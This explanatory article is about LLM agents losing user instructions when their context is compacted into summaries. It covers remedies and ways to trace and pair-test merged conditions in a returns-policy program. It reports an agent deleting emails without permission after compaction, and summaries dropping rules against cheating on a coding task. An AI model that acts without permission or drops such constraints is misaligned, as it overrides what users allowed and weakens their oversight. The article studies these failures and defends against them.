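*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that four models' summaries stayed about the same length however long the input was. As a result, summaries of longer histories keep a smaller share of users' instructions, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context Compaction*. In one setting, summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90% of the instructions the researchers had inserted. For histories of about 100,000 tokens, the average across models and settings was 17%.

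In another experiment, the researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Restating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13, so a model may not follow a rule even when the rule is in its context.

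Repeated summaries make the loss worse, because each one draws on the last. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. Although the researchers had told the models to preserve constraints, an average of 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. If every summary had dropped the same share of the remaining rules as the first, about 2.9 would have been missing by the tenth. The loss was probably slower because the models differed: Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

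Salle and colleagues found that summaries of real coding sessions kept 81% of users' constraints. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A finished feature remains visible in the agent's files, while a ban usually exists only in the conversation. For the same reason, the loss hardly shows in task scores. These results are much better than those in Wang and colleagues' test, perhaps because the constraints were related to the task and the models were stronger.

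The simplest remedy is to keep the rules verbatim instead of summarizing them. The software in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt word for word and adds the summary to it. Keeping a ten-page policy this way takes about 1% of a million-token window. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and copy lasting instructions into a separate list, which the software attached after each compaction. The list held over 90% of the instructions, and models complied in 93% to 96% of cases, up from about 54% on a two-option question where guessing gives 50%. But the small model reads only user messages, so it would miss rules in a file that the agent opens.

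OpenAI introduced another method with GPT-6 Astra, which can keep notes across context windows in the coding tool Codex instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. Earlier windows remain searchable, so the model can look up a requirement that its notes don't contain. OpenAI doesn't report how many conditions survive. Salle and colleagues tried something similar by saving the full history to a file. This didn't improve task scores, but a forgotten ban would hardly affect those scores. As with any lookup, an agent that has forgotten a rule has no cue to search for it.

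### Tracing conditions and testing the boundaries

Hardly any studies of these remedies measured their effect on merged conditions. Huang and colleagues came closest with their path-by-path method, comparing each specification with a human-written one and counting those that were looser. Ayon and colleagues counted bundled claims, and Ayman and colleagues counted tests that fit the wrong requirement. The studies of splitting, recursive reading, software counting and training scored final answers, while those of compaction scored which instructions survived. Whichever remedy someone uses, they still need to check the program itself for merged conditions.

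One check is to trace every condition to the line that implements it. Ayman and colleagues use a table with a row for each requirement and a column for each test, and put a 1 wherever a test covers a requirement. A row without a 1 is an omission. For the merged returns program, a similar table looks like this:

| Condition | Line in the merged program |
|---|---|
| Electronics within 14 days | `days <= 30` |
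| Electronics unopened | `not opened` |
| Clothing within 30 days | `days <= 30` |
| Clothing opened or not | none |
| Gifts earn store credit | `"store credit" if gift` |

The merge appears as one line that serves two conditions with different limits. A shared line can be correct, as with the gift rule, where one line covers both products, so a person has to look at each case. Code can check that every condition number appears in the program, but not that the line does what the condition requires. Tracing also can't find conditions missing from the list, so someone has to compare the list with the document first.

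Tests catch merged conditions that tracing misses if they include cases where similar conditions give different results. If a program applies a 30-day return limit to electronics instead of the correct 14-day limit, tests on days 14 and 31 will still pass, because the program correctly accepts the first return and refuses the second. Only a return between day 15 and day 30 exposes the error.

A reliable way to find such inputs is to use pairs that differ in one respect and should have different results. A program that has merged two conditions gives both inputs the same answer, so it must get at least one wrong. The last column shows the program whose gift rule ended up in a separate piece:

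| Pair of returns | Correct | Merged | Written in two pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened, day 20: electronics / clothing | refuse / refund | **refund** / refund | refuse / refund |
| Opened, day 10: electronics / clothing | refuse / refund | refuse / **refuse** | refuse / refund |
| Unopened electronics, day 5: gift / not a gift | store credit / refund | store credit / refund | **refund** / refund |
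| Clothing, day 5: gift / not a gift | store credit / refund | store credit / refund | store credit / refund |

The third row catches an error that the fourth misses, so a rule that covers several products needs a pair for each one. The number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for 100 conditions, but most can't plausibly merge. It makes sense to start with conditions that share a trigger or set different values for the same thing, such as two deadlines.

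The expected answers should come from a person who reads the policy, or at least from a separate model call given one condition and its exceptions, so that the tests don't repeat the program's misreading.
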